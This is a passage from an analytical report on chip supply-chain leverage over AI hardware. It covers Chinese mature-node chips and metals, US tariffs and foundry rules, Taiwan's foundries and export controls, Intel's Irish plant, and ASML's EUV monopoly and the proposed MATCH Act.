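In 2025, the pressure from the dispute fell on the car industry. The Dutch government says Nexperia's chips are used in cars and consumer electronics. The European Commission, S&P Global and ECG describe the effects on carmakers and their suppliers but mention no delays to AI servers or data centres. The Commission does say that a "multitude" of other industries might still run short of chips.

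AI servers use such parts too. Nexperia claims that its components are in virtually every commercial electronic design, and any server board has diodes and small transistors on it. Server makers were probably less exposed because they build far fewer machines than carmakers, can accept parts without the special approvals that car electronics need, and can pay almost any price for a component worth a few cents. They may also have used up stocks without disclosing it, so the lack of reported shortages is only moderate evidence that they had enough parts.

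If anything, AI demand helped to fill the gap. Yicai Global reports that several power-chip makers expanded in 2026 because of demand from AI and other sources, and that industry insiders thought these companies had probably taken some of Nexperia China's customers. So a Chinese ban that stops car factories can move business to companies that supply AI data centres.

### China's build-out

If any region has leverage through mature nodes, it is most likely China. Its share of the world's spending on chip factories and equipment rose from 6.8 per cent in 2012 to 42.3 per cent in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Future Horizons reproduced by the European Commission. The share then fell to 36.5 per cent in 2025 and 31.5 per cent in the first months of 2026. This need not mean that Chinese companies are spending less, since the AI boom has raised spending on advanced plants elsewhere.

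China's share of spending is an imperfect measure of its share of new mature-node capacity. Its share of capacity could be higher, because a dollar buys much more capacity on an old process than on a new one, and export controls have kept most Chinese factories away from the leading edge. But some of the money went into memory plants, attempts at advanced processes, and machines bought early for fear of further controls.

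China also has a large share of chip packaging and testing, the step that mattered at Nexperia. China and Taiwan together have most of the world's contract packaging and test sites, and in 2024 they supplied 35 per cent of the €43.6 billion of chips that the EU imported. The Commission warns that customs figures record where a chip was finished, so some of these imports contain European silicon. For judging exposure to an export ban, however, the place of finishing is more useful than the origin of the silicon, because a ban stops a chip where it is finished.

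Cheap Chinese supply could increase dependence on China over time. Nexperia China cut the prices of some devices in August 2026, when other makers of power chips were raising theirs. Its manager attributed the cuts to the move to 12-inch wafers. If Chinese companies can hold prices down for years, foreign factories may close or never open, leaving customers with fewer alternatives in a dispute.

### The American response

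The United States began investigating this risk in the last months of the Biden administration under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) respond to unfair foreign trade practices. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*, the investigation covered Chinese mature-node chips, including those inside products for the defence, car, medical, aerospace, telecoms and electricity industries. Data centres are not on that list, although they depend on the electricity grid.

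USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) concludes that China's targeting of the semiconductor industry justifies tariffs, but sets the rate at zero until 23 June 2027. USTR will announce the later rate at least 30 days before that date. Transport Topics' *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* links the delay to the truce between Trump and Xi. The new tariff will cover 18 tariff lines and be added to the existing 50 per cent duty on Chinese semiconductors, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026).

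In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, including China, burdened American commerce. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that China faces a proposed increase in duties of 15 to 20 per cent, announced a week after another summit between Trump and Xi. The finding concerns manufacturing in general, so the tariff under the specific action on Chinese legacy chips is still zero.

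These tariffs may do little to reduce AI's dependence on Chinese chips, because a duty on loose chips probably misses a Chinese part that arrives in the United States already soldered to a server board from Taiwan or Mexico. Washington has also been careful not to raise the cost of AI. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, notes that American data centres are exempt from a separate 25 per cent tariff on semiconductors, and that a review that could end the exemption was overdue in August.

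### Chinese chips in cars and in AI servers

Limited evidence supports the usual reply to worries about China, which is that AI servers contain fewer Chinese chips than cars do. The Chinese parts that TechInsights identified in its Supermicro server were small memory chips, which several other companies also make. No comparable count covers a whole rack, and the BIS survey found that many companies cannot tell whether their products contain chips from Chinese foundries.

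Market shares also suggest that losing Chinese power chips would add little to the cost of an AI rack. Hangzhou Silan and BYD, the two Chinese companies in Omdia's top ten for discretes and modules, together have 6.3 per cent of the world market. If they had the same share in AI racks, the substitution formula implies that losing them would raise power chip prices by 1.6 to 14 per cent, or about $340 to $2,900 on a $3 million rack. Raising the Chinese share to a third, to allow for smaller firms and for foreign chips packaged in China, gives about $2,200 to $26,000, which is still under 1 per cent of the rack's price.

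The first months of a ban would be worse. A voltage regulator sold under an American or European brand may be packaged in China, as Nexperia's chips were in Dongguan, and a server maker might learn this only when deliveries stopped. But a Chinese ban on chips for AI would also invite retaliation against China's weakest point, its access to American accelerators, so Beijing would be putting its own AI companies at risk to delay American ones.

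### Gallium and germanium

China has more leverage over AI hardware through two metals, gallium and germanium. Gallium is used in gallium nitride power switches and in chips for radio and optical links. Germanium is used in optical fibre, some silicon photonics and parts of the most advanced transistors. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium. By the European Commission's figures, it also produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, with the United States at 16 per cent and Britain at 3 per cent.

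The substitution formula gives a very different result here than for power chips. Losing 79 per cent of germanium supply multiplies the price by about 1.5 if buyers can easily switch and by 23 if they cannot. Both figures are far below those for gallium. The Commission thinks diversification is more feasible for germanium than for gallium, which refiners mostly recover as a by-product of making alumina from bauxite. A new gallium supplier therefore needs its own alumina industry or must add recovery equipment to someone else's.

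China began requiring export licences for both metals on 1 August 2023, which many observers saw as a response to Western limits on its access to chipmaking equipment. The Commission reports that prices rose by around 20 per cent. In December 2024 China barred sales to the United States in principle. It suspended that ban in November 2025 as part of the truce and has now extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

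The suspensions of the metals ban and the Affiliates Rule expire within three weeks of each other. Both governments seem to be keeping these measures ready for the next round of talks, which is better evidence of leverage than any published market share. China's leverage in this exchange comes from its metal refineries, not its power-chip factories, and the buyers it can threaten include chip factories in other countries.

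## What hosting leading-edge factories gives a government

Taiwan hosts most of the factories that make AI processors, and AI companies cannot do without these chips or quickly find another source. This should give Taiwan's government far more leverage than any government that hosts power-chip plants. Yet when TSMC stopped taking some Chinese orders in November 2026, it was following new American rules.

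### Where the leading-edge factories are

China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87 per cent of the world's total wafer capacity in 2025, according to OECD figures that the European Commission cites. Taiwan had 77 per cent of foundry capacity at 7 nm and below in 2023, and South Korea had the other 23 per cent. These shares exclude Intel's own factories. They also give no share to SMIC, China's largest foundry, although it was already making 7 nm-class chips for Huawei that year. *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) puts SMIC's best stable process one to two generations behind TSMC's.

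Chipmakers have since added leading-edge capacity in the United States. TSMC's first Arizona plant can make 4 nm and 5 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban*. In October 2025, Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from that plant. Intel also makes chips in Arizona on 18A, its newest process. Samsung's plant at Taylor, Texas, is meant for 2 nm-class chips, and Tesla has signed up as a customer.

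Hart reports that TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown to $265 billion, for ten factories and two packaging plants. The figure comes from a small news site and covers many years of spending, so it is a poor guide to present output. TSMC is also expanding at home, where it runs 19 advanced process and packaging sites, according to Focus Taiwan. The American plants may therefore have reduced Taiwan's share less than the planned spending would lead one to expect.

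The substitution formula gives much larger effects here than it did for power chips. Losing South Korea's 23 per cent would multiply the price of leading-edge manufacturing by 1.07 if customers could easily change foundries and by 1.7 if they could not. Losing Taiwan's 77 per cent would multiply it by 1.4 in the first case and by 19 in the second. The higher figures are closer to the truth, because engineers design a chip for one factory's process, and Samsung cannot make a chip designed for TSMC. Nvidia would have to redo much of the physical design and then wait most of a year for mass production. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running, so AI companies could still train and run models but would receive few new processors for a year or more.

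Losing South Korea's foundries would matter much less, and the country has a stronger position in memory. Hosting chip factories has not protected it from other countries' pressure either. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime labour, Japan tightened exports of three materials that South Korean chip and display makers needed, and did not fully lift the controls until 2023.

### Four parties with a say over one chip

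The premises about need and replacement clearly hold for Taiwan. Whether it can lawfully withhold the chips, and bear the consequences, depends on the company that owns the factory, the company that designed the chip, and the state whose technology the factory uses, because each has some say over the chips.

| Chip | Host state | Factory's owner | Designer | Main outside source of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
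| Nvidia Blackwell, made in Taiwan | Taiwan | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nvidia (US) | United States |
| Nvidia Blackwell, made in Arizona | United States | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nvidia (US) | United States |
| Intel Xeon 6, made at Leixlip | Ireland | Intel (US) | Intel (US) | United States |

The host government can stop exports or refuse permission to build factories. The factory's owner decides how to divide scarce capacity among its customers. The chip's designer owns the design and chooses who may buy the finished chip, so TSMC cannot sell Nvidia's Blackwell processors on its own. The United States can require a licence for the sale under the foreign direct product rule.

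Taiwan, Washington and Nvidia can each block a sale of AI accelerators, so Taiwan could refuse to let a shipment leave but could not promise one to a friendly government if either of the others objected. A host's factories are therefore much more useful for causing a shortage than for securing its own access to AI or offering access to others.

Taiwan is TSMC's home state as well as its host, so it can regulate what the company builds abroad. Ireland has no such power over Intel. It has authority over the Leixlip site, but Intel makes its investment decisions in California.

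### How Washington decides whom TSMC serves

The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei found a way around the ban. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, writes in a letter published by the committee (*Moolenaar*, 2026) that Huawei used a front company, Sophgo, to obtain millions of dies (single chips cut from a wafer, before packaging) from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. The dies were for Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

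The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a rule that shifts the burden of proof onto foundries and their customers. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains that the earlier controls depended on a chip's performance, which is hard for a foundry to judge from a design file, and that contracts could forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all. One warning sign was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A dishonest customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company build it into a more powerful package.

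A foundry does know which process it used, and it can check the transistor count with the packaging company. The rule therefore presumes that advanced logic dies, broadly those made at 16 nm or below, are controlled AI chips that need an American licence for any destination in the world. A foundry can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved finishes the chip and vouches for it.
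- The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, has no parent company in China or another country of concern, and gives the foundry information that the foundry must report to BIS.

The last route was meant to narrow in April 2026, when designers would have had to apply for approval to keep using it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved that date to 31 December 2026 (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026).

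The reporting duty lets American officials learn who is ordering advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, although the United States does not host those factories. Farrell and Newman call this a panopticon effect. Taiwan could demand similar reports, and for a government that only wants to know who is building up compute, the power to do so may be the most useful thing about hosting the factories.

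Another rule affects how TSMC uses its production lines. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to review exports to China of Nvidia's H200, an accelerator one generation older than Blackwell, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify that making the chips will not divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, from customers in the United States. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

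The easier policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, where an independent laboratory must also test them first. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to cross the Pacific twice to reach a Chinese buyer under this policy. Taiwan's government has no formal part in the decision.

American control has had gaps. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of worldwide chip controls. The foundry rule was tied to those controls, so it was possible to argue that it had lapsed too. Moolenaar was still asking BIS to clarify whether the foundry rule applied in August 2026, though he noted that many companies already behaved as if it did. In June 2026 two senators urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip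 loophole* (2026).

Under American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026, a foundry can no longer rely on the specifications its customer supplies, as Morales (2026) reports in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customers obtain American licences. Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC has said publicly only that it will comply where the rules apply. According to Morales, the change also threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars.

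A threshold at 16 nm also matters for Europe, because TSMC's joint venture in Dresden plans to move to 16/12 nm production. The 2025 rule covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so the Dresden plant would have to vet its customers to American standards even for sales within Germany.

TSMC has strong reasons to obey. It cannot run its factories without American equipment and software, and North American customers provide about three-quarters of its revenue.

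### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has its own licensing system for strategic high-tech goods and a list of foreign organisations whose orders get extra scrutiny, to which it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. Exporters that break the rules face fines of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (about $2,000 to $100,000), according to a post on SemiWiki, an industry forum. The largest fine is about a thirtieth of the price of one NVL72 rack. The government can also suspend a company's trading rights for up to a year, which would hurt an exporter far more.

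These listings brought Taiwan closer to American policy, since Washington had restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China, again to align with the United States (The Business Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not then a crime in Taiwan. Leaders in Taipei had expressed discomfort about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world. Taipei could ask for something in return for enforcing controls, because its police and customs officers can act inside Taiwan in ways American officials cannot. So far, though, its controls on AI chips have mainly served a policy that Washington designed.

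Taiwan's one attempt to use chip exports for its own ends lasted two days. South Africa, which has close ties to China, wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office and move it from the capital, Pretoria, to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that exporters would need prior approval for most chips sold to South Africa (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move*, 2025). The measure covered 47 products, including diodes (O'Kane, *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls*, 2025), so it reached well beyond leading-edge processors.

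On 25 September the economics ministry suspended the measure. Taiwan's foreign ministry linked the decision to a South African request for negotiations, according to BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025). If that was the reason, the threat led to a small concession. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) gives a different but compatible motive, a reported fear that political intervention would undermine confidence in TSMC.

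South Africa was an easy target because it had a small electronics industry and little means of retaliating, but Taiwan's government may still have found the damage to TSMC's reputation too great. A foundry's customers hand over their designs and plan years ahead around its factories, so they need to trust that its government will not interrupt deliveries over an unrelated dispute. Threatening American companies would damage that trust far more.

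Some people think Taiwan gave up too early. Vaswani (2025), in *Taiwan Should Play Its Chips Card More Often*, argues that the restriction was necessary and that Taiwan has only a short time to turn its technological lead into diplomatic influence. The government has kept the option open. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said in November 2025 that export curbs were among the options being assessed (Bloomberg, *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs*, 2025).

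### The silicon shield

Taiwan's factories may protect it even if its government never threatens anyone. The journalist Craig Addison popularised this idea in a 2001 book, *Silicon Shield*. An attack on Taiwan would stop factories that China's industry relies on, so Beijing has a reason to hold back. The United States relies on them too, so it has a reason to help defend the island.

This protection is not leverage as defined here, because it does not depend on any choice Taipei makes. A war or blockade would shut the factories whatever Taiwan's government wanted, since they need steady electricity and imported chemicals and spare parts. The shield could affect decisions about war, but it gives Taiwan no obvious way to set conditions on how American companies develop AI.

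Critics worry that building factories in the United States weakens the shield, since Washington would have less to lose if Taiwan's plants stopped. The substitution formula supports this worry. If foundries are hard to replace, a fall in Taiwan's share of leading-edge foundry capacity from 77 to 60 per cent would reduce the price factor for losing all of Taiwan's capacity from 19 to about 6.

In January 2026 Taiwan agreed to a trade deal with the United States that lowered the tariff on its exports from 20 to 15 per cent, while TSMC and other chipmakers were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in America. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called the investment an "extension and expansion" of Taiwan's technology industry and denied that the industry was relocating. Taiwan's chips probably helped it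 get the lower rate. But chipmakers were also building factories in America, as Washington wanted, which suggests that the United States had at least as much leverage over Taiwan as Taiwan had over it.

Taiwan's policy is to keep the newest technology at home. In March 2025 a minister confirmed that an "N-1" rule would apply to TSMC's American investment, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan enforces protection rule on TSMC's U.S. investment* (2025). Under this rule, TSMC may use a process abroad only if it is at least one generation behind the best one in Taiwan. The legislature then revised the industrial innovation law, and the new Article 22 lets officials attach conditions to investments abroad, according to heise online's *Now official*. The text published by Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs lets the cabinet decide when the article takes effect.

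Officials have since described a stricter version that would keep foreign plants two generations behind. Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy minister for science and technology, said that if TSMC developed a 1.4 nm-class process at home, it could take only its 1.6 nm-class process abroad. Tom's Hardware notes that the delay could be two years or four, depending on how one counts generations. The government must also approve large investments in advance. In July 2026 Taiwan's investment review office approved a further $20 billion for a wafer factory and a packaging plant in Arizona, according to *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion Arizona expansion* (Han, 2026).

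The two-generation rule does little to keep AI accelerators in Taiwan, because accelerators seldom use the newest process. TSMC makes Blackwell on a 4 nm-class process, which already runs in Arizona, and it had newer 3 nm and 2 nm processes in Taiwan by the end of 2025. Phone makers usually adopt a new process before the makers of large AI chips do. The rule could delay each new accelerator's move to America by a year or two, but would not prevent it. It may protect a more durable advantage, TSMC's research. If the engineers who develop each process stay in Taiwan, the Arizona plants will need their help for every upgrade.

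American export controls also weaken China's reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone. The less Chinese designers can order from TSMC below 28 nm, the less Chinese companies lose if TSMC's leading-edge plants stop production. China would still lose a great deal from a war over Taiwan, including other imports and most of its trade with the West.

### Intel's plant at Leixlip

Intel's factory at Leixlip, near Dublin, is the EU's only leading-edge plant and produces roughly 35,000 wafers a month. The European Commission considers its Intel 3 process one generation behind the state of the art. The plant makes Xeon processors for servers and Core Ultra chips for personal computers. In April 2026 Intel agreed to buy back, for $14.2 billion, the 49 per cent of the factory's holding company that it had sold two years earlier to investors led by the American firm Apollo (Intel 2026). In July it announced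 a further €5 billion to expand production there (Intel).

Ireland could stop production. The plant stands on Irish soil, and Ireland licenses exports under EU rules that let member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The loss would affect AI companies, because many AI servers use Xeons as host processors. *Intel's big $5 billion bet on Ireland* (James, 2026) reports that Intel says it already cannot meet demand, so a ban would cause a shortage for some months.

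If Leixlip stopped supplying Xeons, AI companies would have two established alternatives. Server makers could turn to AMD, whose processors TSMC makes, and Nvidia already uses its own processors instead of Xeons in its rack systems. Switching would take time, because both need boards designed for them. Accelerator supply would not be affected, because Leixlip makes none.

Ireland would also have trouble running the plant against Intel's wishes. The process recipes come from Intel's engineers in the United States, and Washington could control their export to Ireland. Intel makes many of its lithography masks in California, where it was expanding production in 2026 (Intel). A Dutch-style order could keep Intel from closing the factory or moving its machines, but it could not make Intel supply the recipes and masks the factory needs to make new chips.

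A dispute would cost Ireland a great deal. Intel employs 4,900 people at Leixlip and has invested more than €30 billion in the country since 1989, and Ireland relies heavily on tax revenue from American companies. Intel could put its next investment in Arizona, where it already makes its most advanced chips. The US government would also have a reason to step in, because it took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025.

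The EU as a whole could better withstand American retaliation, but it has little authority over this plant. The 2023 Chips Act lets the Commission require factories to put urgent European orders first during a supply crisis, but only if they have a special status under the act or their owners accepted the duty in return for public money. James describes the 2026 expansion as self-funded, so it gives the EU no such power over the new capacity.

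An agreement with Intel would be more realistic than an order. Intel says the expansion will increase what it can deliver to customers of Intel Foundry, its manufacturing arm, but the largest of those customers are Intel's own product divisions. The Commission notes that Leixlip also has some foundry capacity at 16 nm. The EU could offer to pay Intel to open a share of its Intel 3 lines to European designers, who now have to go to Taiwan or South Korea for chips of this kind. This would only partly improve security of supply, because Intel packages its chips outside the EU and has cancelled its planned assembly plant in Poland. A European designer's wafers would still have to leave Europe to be packaged.

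## ASML's lithography monopoly and what the Netherlands can do with it

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all print their leading-edge chips with EUV machines from ASML, which is based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. ASML is a better candidate for European leverage than Intel's Irish plant, because its headquarters and final assembly are in the EU and no other company makes EUV machines. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's exports to China several times since 2019, each time under pressure from Washington. It has never publicly threatened to withhold machines from the United States or its allies.

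### How an EUV machine works

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one pass is roughly

w = k λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the factory's skill and is about 0.3 in good production. ASML's best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which they reach by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Engineers call them immersion machines. They print lines about 43 nm wide. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5 nm light and an aperture of 0.33, prints lines about 12 nm wide.

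The narrowest wires in a 5 nm-class chip are roughly 15 nm wide. EUV can print them in one pass, while a DUV immersion machine needs at least three, which must line up almost perfectly. Factories without EUV can use this slower route, so most of the export dispute has been about DUV machines.

EUV light is hard to make and hard to steer. Dylan describes a laser that hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, striking each droplet twice and heating it to about 220,000 °C so that it gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be steered with mirrors coated with many layers, each a few nanometres thick. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so less than 3 per cent (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be extremely bright and the mirrors nearly perfect.

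Zeiss, in Germany, is the only maker of the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser, and Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source around it from more than 450,000 components. ASML also relies on HMI, its subsidiary in San Jose, California, for the electron-beam tools that find defects on a wafer. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Wilton, Connecticut.

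### Why there is only one supplier

ASML owes its monopoly partly to American policy in the 1990s. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and Intel set up a consortium, EUV-LLC, to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started their own European consortium in 1998, and the two merged a year later. Trade tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, then ASML's main rivals. ASML received a licence to make EUV machines, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which also had one. After that, no other lithography company had access to the American patents. ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the Department of Energy, so the US government has had some legal control over the technology from the start.

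Dylan estimates that a newcomer today would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on development. It would also need engineers with years of practice, because some jobs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle that releases the tin, can only be learned on the machine. Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it, but the stamps wear out too quickly for leading-edge production. Nikon still competes with ASML in DUV immersion machines but not in EUV.

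ASML therefore meets the first of Dylan's three conditions for leverage, an asset that leading powers cannot easily replace, more clearly than any other European company. Its share in the substitution formula is 100 per cent, which gives an infinite price increase at any elasticity.

### Export controls since 2019

In 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, the Dutch government withdrew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) treats this as the first of several cases in which Dutch policy followed American priorities. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

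The controls on DUV machines came later and in stages. They depend on overlay, the error in how a machine aligns a new pattern with the previous one. Overlay is a sensible criterion because a factory that prints one layer in several passes needs those passes to line up.

| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
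| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit sales of DUV immersion machines to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less (ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires licences for machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nm (including the NXT:1970i and 1980i) if they are going to advanced factories |
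| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the same second group of machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The October 2023 American rule applied to Dutch-built machines without Dutch consent. BIS cut the usual 25 per cent threshold for American content to zero for these machines, so a single controlled part was enough to bring one under the rule. The Netherlands regained authority over the machines only by adopting the same limits in 2024. The American rule then stopped applying to them, and ASML had to apply to The Hague rather than Washington for licences.

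### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover more DUV machines than existing rules do. According to Casteels, the American controls would extend to any machine with even one American component or piece of software, including nearly everything ASML builds.

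The servicing rules may hurt Chinese factories more than the sales rules, because ASML has already sold many DUV machines to China, and those machines need spare parts and visits from its engineers. An early version of the bill would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines there. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators in Congress have since softened this, so ASML would need American permission instead.

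ASML could lose a lot of business in China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* gives China 27 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue, while Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (Poitiers and Schenk, 2026) gives 33 per cent of sales. The larger figure probably covers only machines, while the smaller one also includes servicing. ASML expects China's share to be about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026) reports that JP Morgan recently cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the proposed act.

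By 8 December 2026 the bill had not become law. In July reporters learned that it would go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in it is much more likely to pass than a standalone bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree.

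Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the MATCH Act is too broad and may slip to 2027 if Congress cannot amend it in time. Democrats will control both houses from January. That may not help ASML much, because Gallego expects enough support to keep restricting China's access to chip technology, and Elizabeth Warren, a senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backs all three bills. A delay would give the Dutch government more time to seek amendments but probably would not kill the bill.

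The Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said that the Netherlands decides its own export policy. Sjoerdsma planned to lobby the government and Congress in Washington on 9 and 10 December. He had also gone in June, on what NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes as the second trip by Dutch ministers in a short time. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The news reports of these protests mention no threat to withhold anything from the United States.

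Most of the arguments against the bill appeal to American interests. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. CSIS adds that Chinese memory-chip makers rely heavily on ASML machines, and that disrupting their production would worsen a memory shortage that already raises the cost of AI data centres. CSIS also estimates that domestic lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of China's needs, although Beijing has told chip factories to buy at least half their equipment at home. These arguments may well persuade some senators, but making them is ordinary lobbying, which any government could do without a chokepoint.

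### What former officials told Dylan

The best evidence on Dutch influence comes from Dylan's interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 talks. Dylan chose ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning if controlling a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage anywhere, it should do so here.

Some evidence suggests that the Netherlands has real influence. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all, before the Netherlands had restricted any DUV machines. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, called the controls a "down payment" to show allies that the United States also had something at stake. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material, were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

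Timing also seemed to favour the Dutch. Five months passed between the January 2023 deal and the Dutch rules, and in September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

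Other evidence from the interviews weakens this reading. American officials must have expected the 2022 controls to slow Chinese chipmaking when they imposed them, so they may have given up little by making the concession. The two governments had agreed the timetable of the January deal in advance. When American officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, the Dutch government revoked some of the licences. Several former American officials regretted not going further and faster.

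One of the officials called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". The officials said Washington did not apply it to ASML from the start mainly because the Biden administration was committed to its alliances. Some also feared that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, which would weaken American control in the long run. No former American official cited the risk of Dutch retaliation, so by Dylan's strict test of leverage, the Netherlands had almost none.

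I would read the finding more narrowly than that. Dylan spent a few weeks on the research, so the sample is probably small. The American interviewees have some reason to say that a small ally never deterred them, and they were looking back on talks that had gone their way. Most importantly, the Netherlands was deciding whether to stop selling to China, and nobody in The Hague was proposing to stop selling to TSMC or Intel, so Washington had no Dutch threat to respond to. The interviews therefore show that Washington was not worried when there was no threat, and they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to an explicit one.

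It also matters that the talks concerned China's access to DUV machines, not the supply of EUV machines for American AI chips. Frontier AI has become far more important to the US government since 2022, so a threat to the EUV supply would get much more attention now and might also bring a harsher response.

If alliance loyalty held Washington back, Dutch influence could disappear under an administration that values alliances less. The MATCH Act is consistent with this, since it would write into law the coercion that Biden's officials chose to avoid. Washington's worry that companies will design out American parts is a more durable restraint, but it is weak in ASML's case because ASML would have to replace a light source from San Diego that took decades to develop.

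### Does Washington need Dutch consent?

Poitiers and Schenk argue that the EU should aim to be indispensable by holding steps in the supply chain that others cannot avoid. Their main example is ASML, because American controls on lithography exports to China "only function with Dutch cooperation". In their view, this gives Europe some influence over American policy and a credible threat of retaliation, and it makes other countries want Europe to stay stable and well supplied.

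Casteels accepts that ASML is a chokepoint but argues that Europe cannot use it freely. Less than 1 per cent of ASML's revenue of over €32 billion in 2025 came from Europe, and its largest customer is TSMC. The technology includes American parts, so American law can apply to the machines. Casteels also objects that Bruegel treats the Netherlands as if it were Europe. Export control is a national power, and the United States prefers to deal with one government at a time. The Netherlands could not easily replace American markets and components, and the United States can act without Dutch consent.

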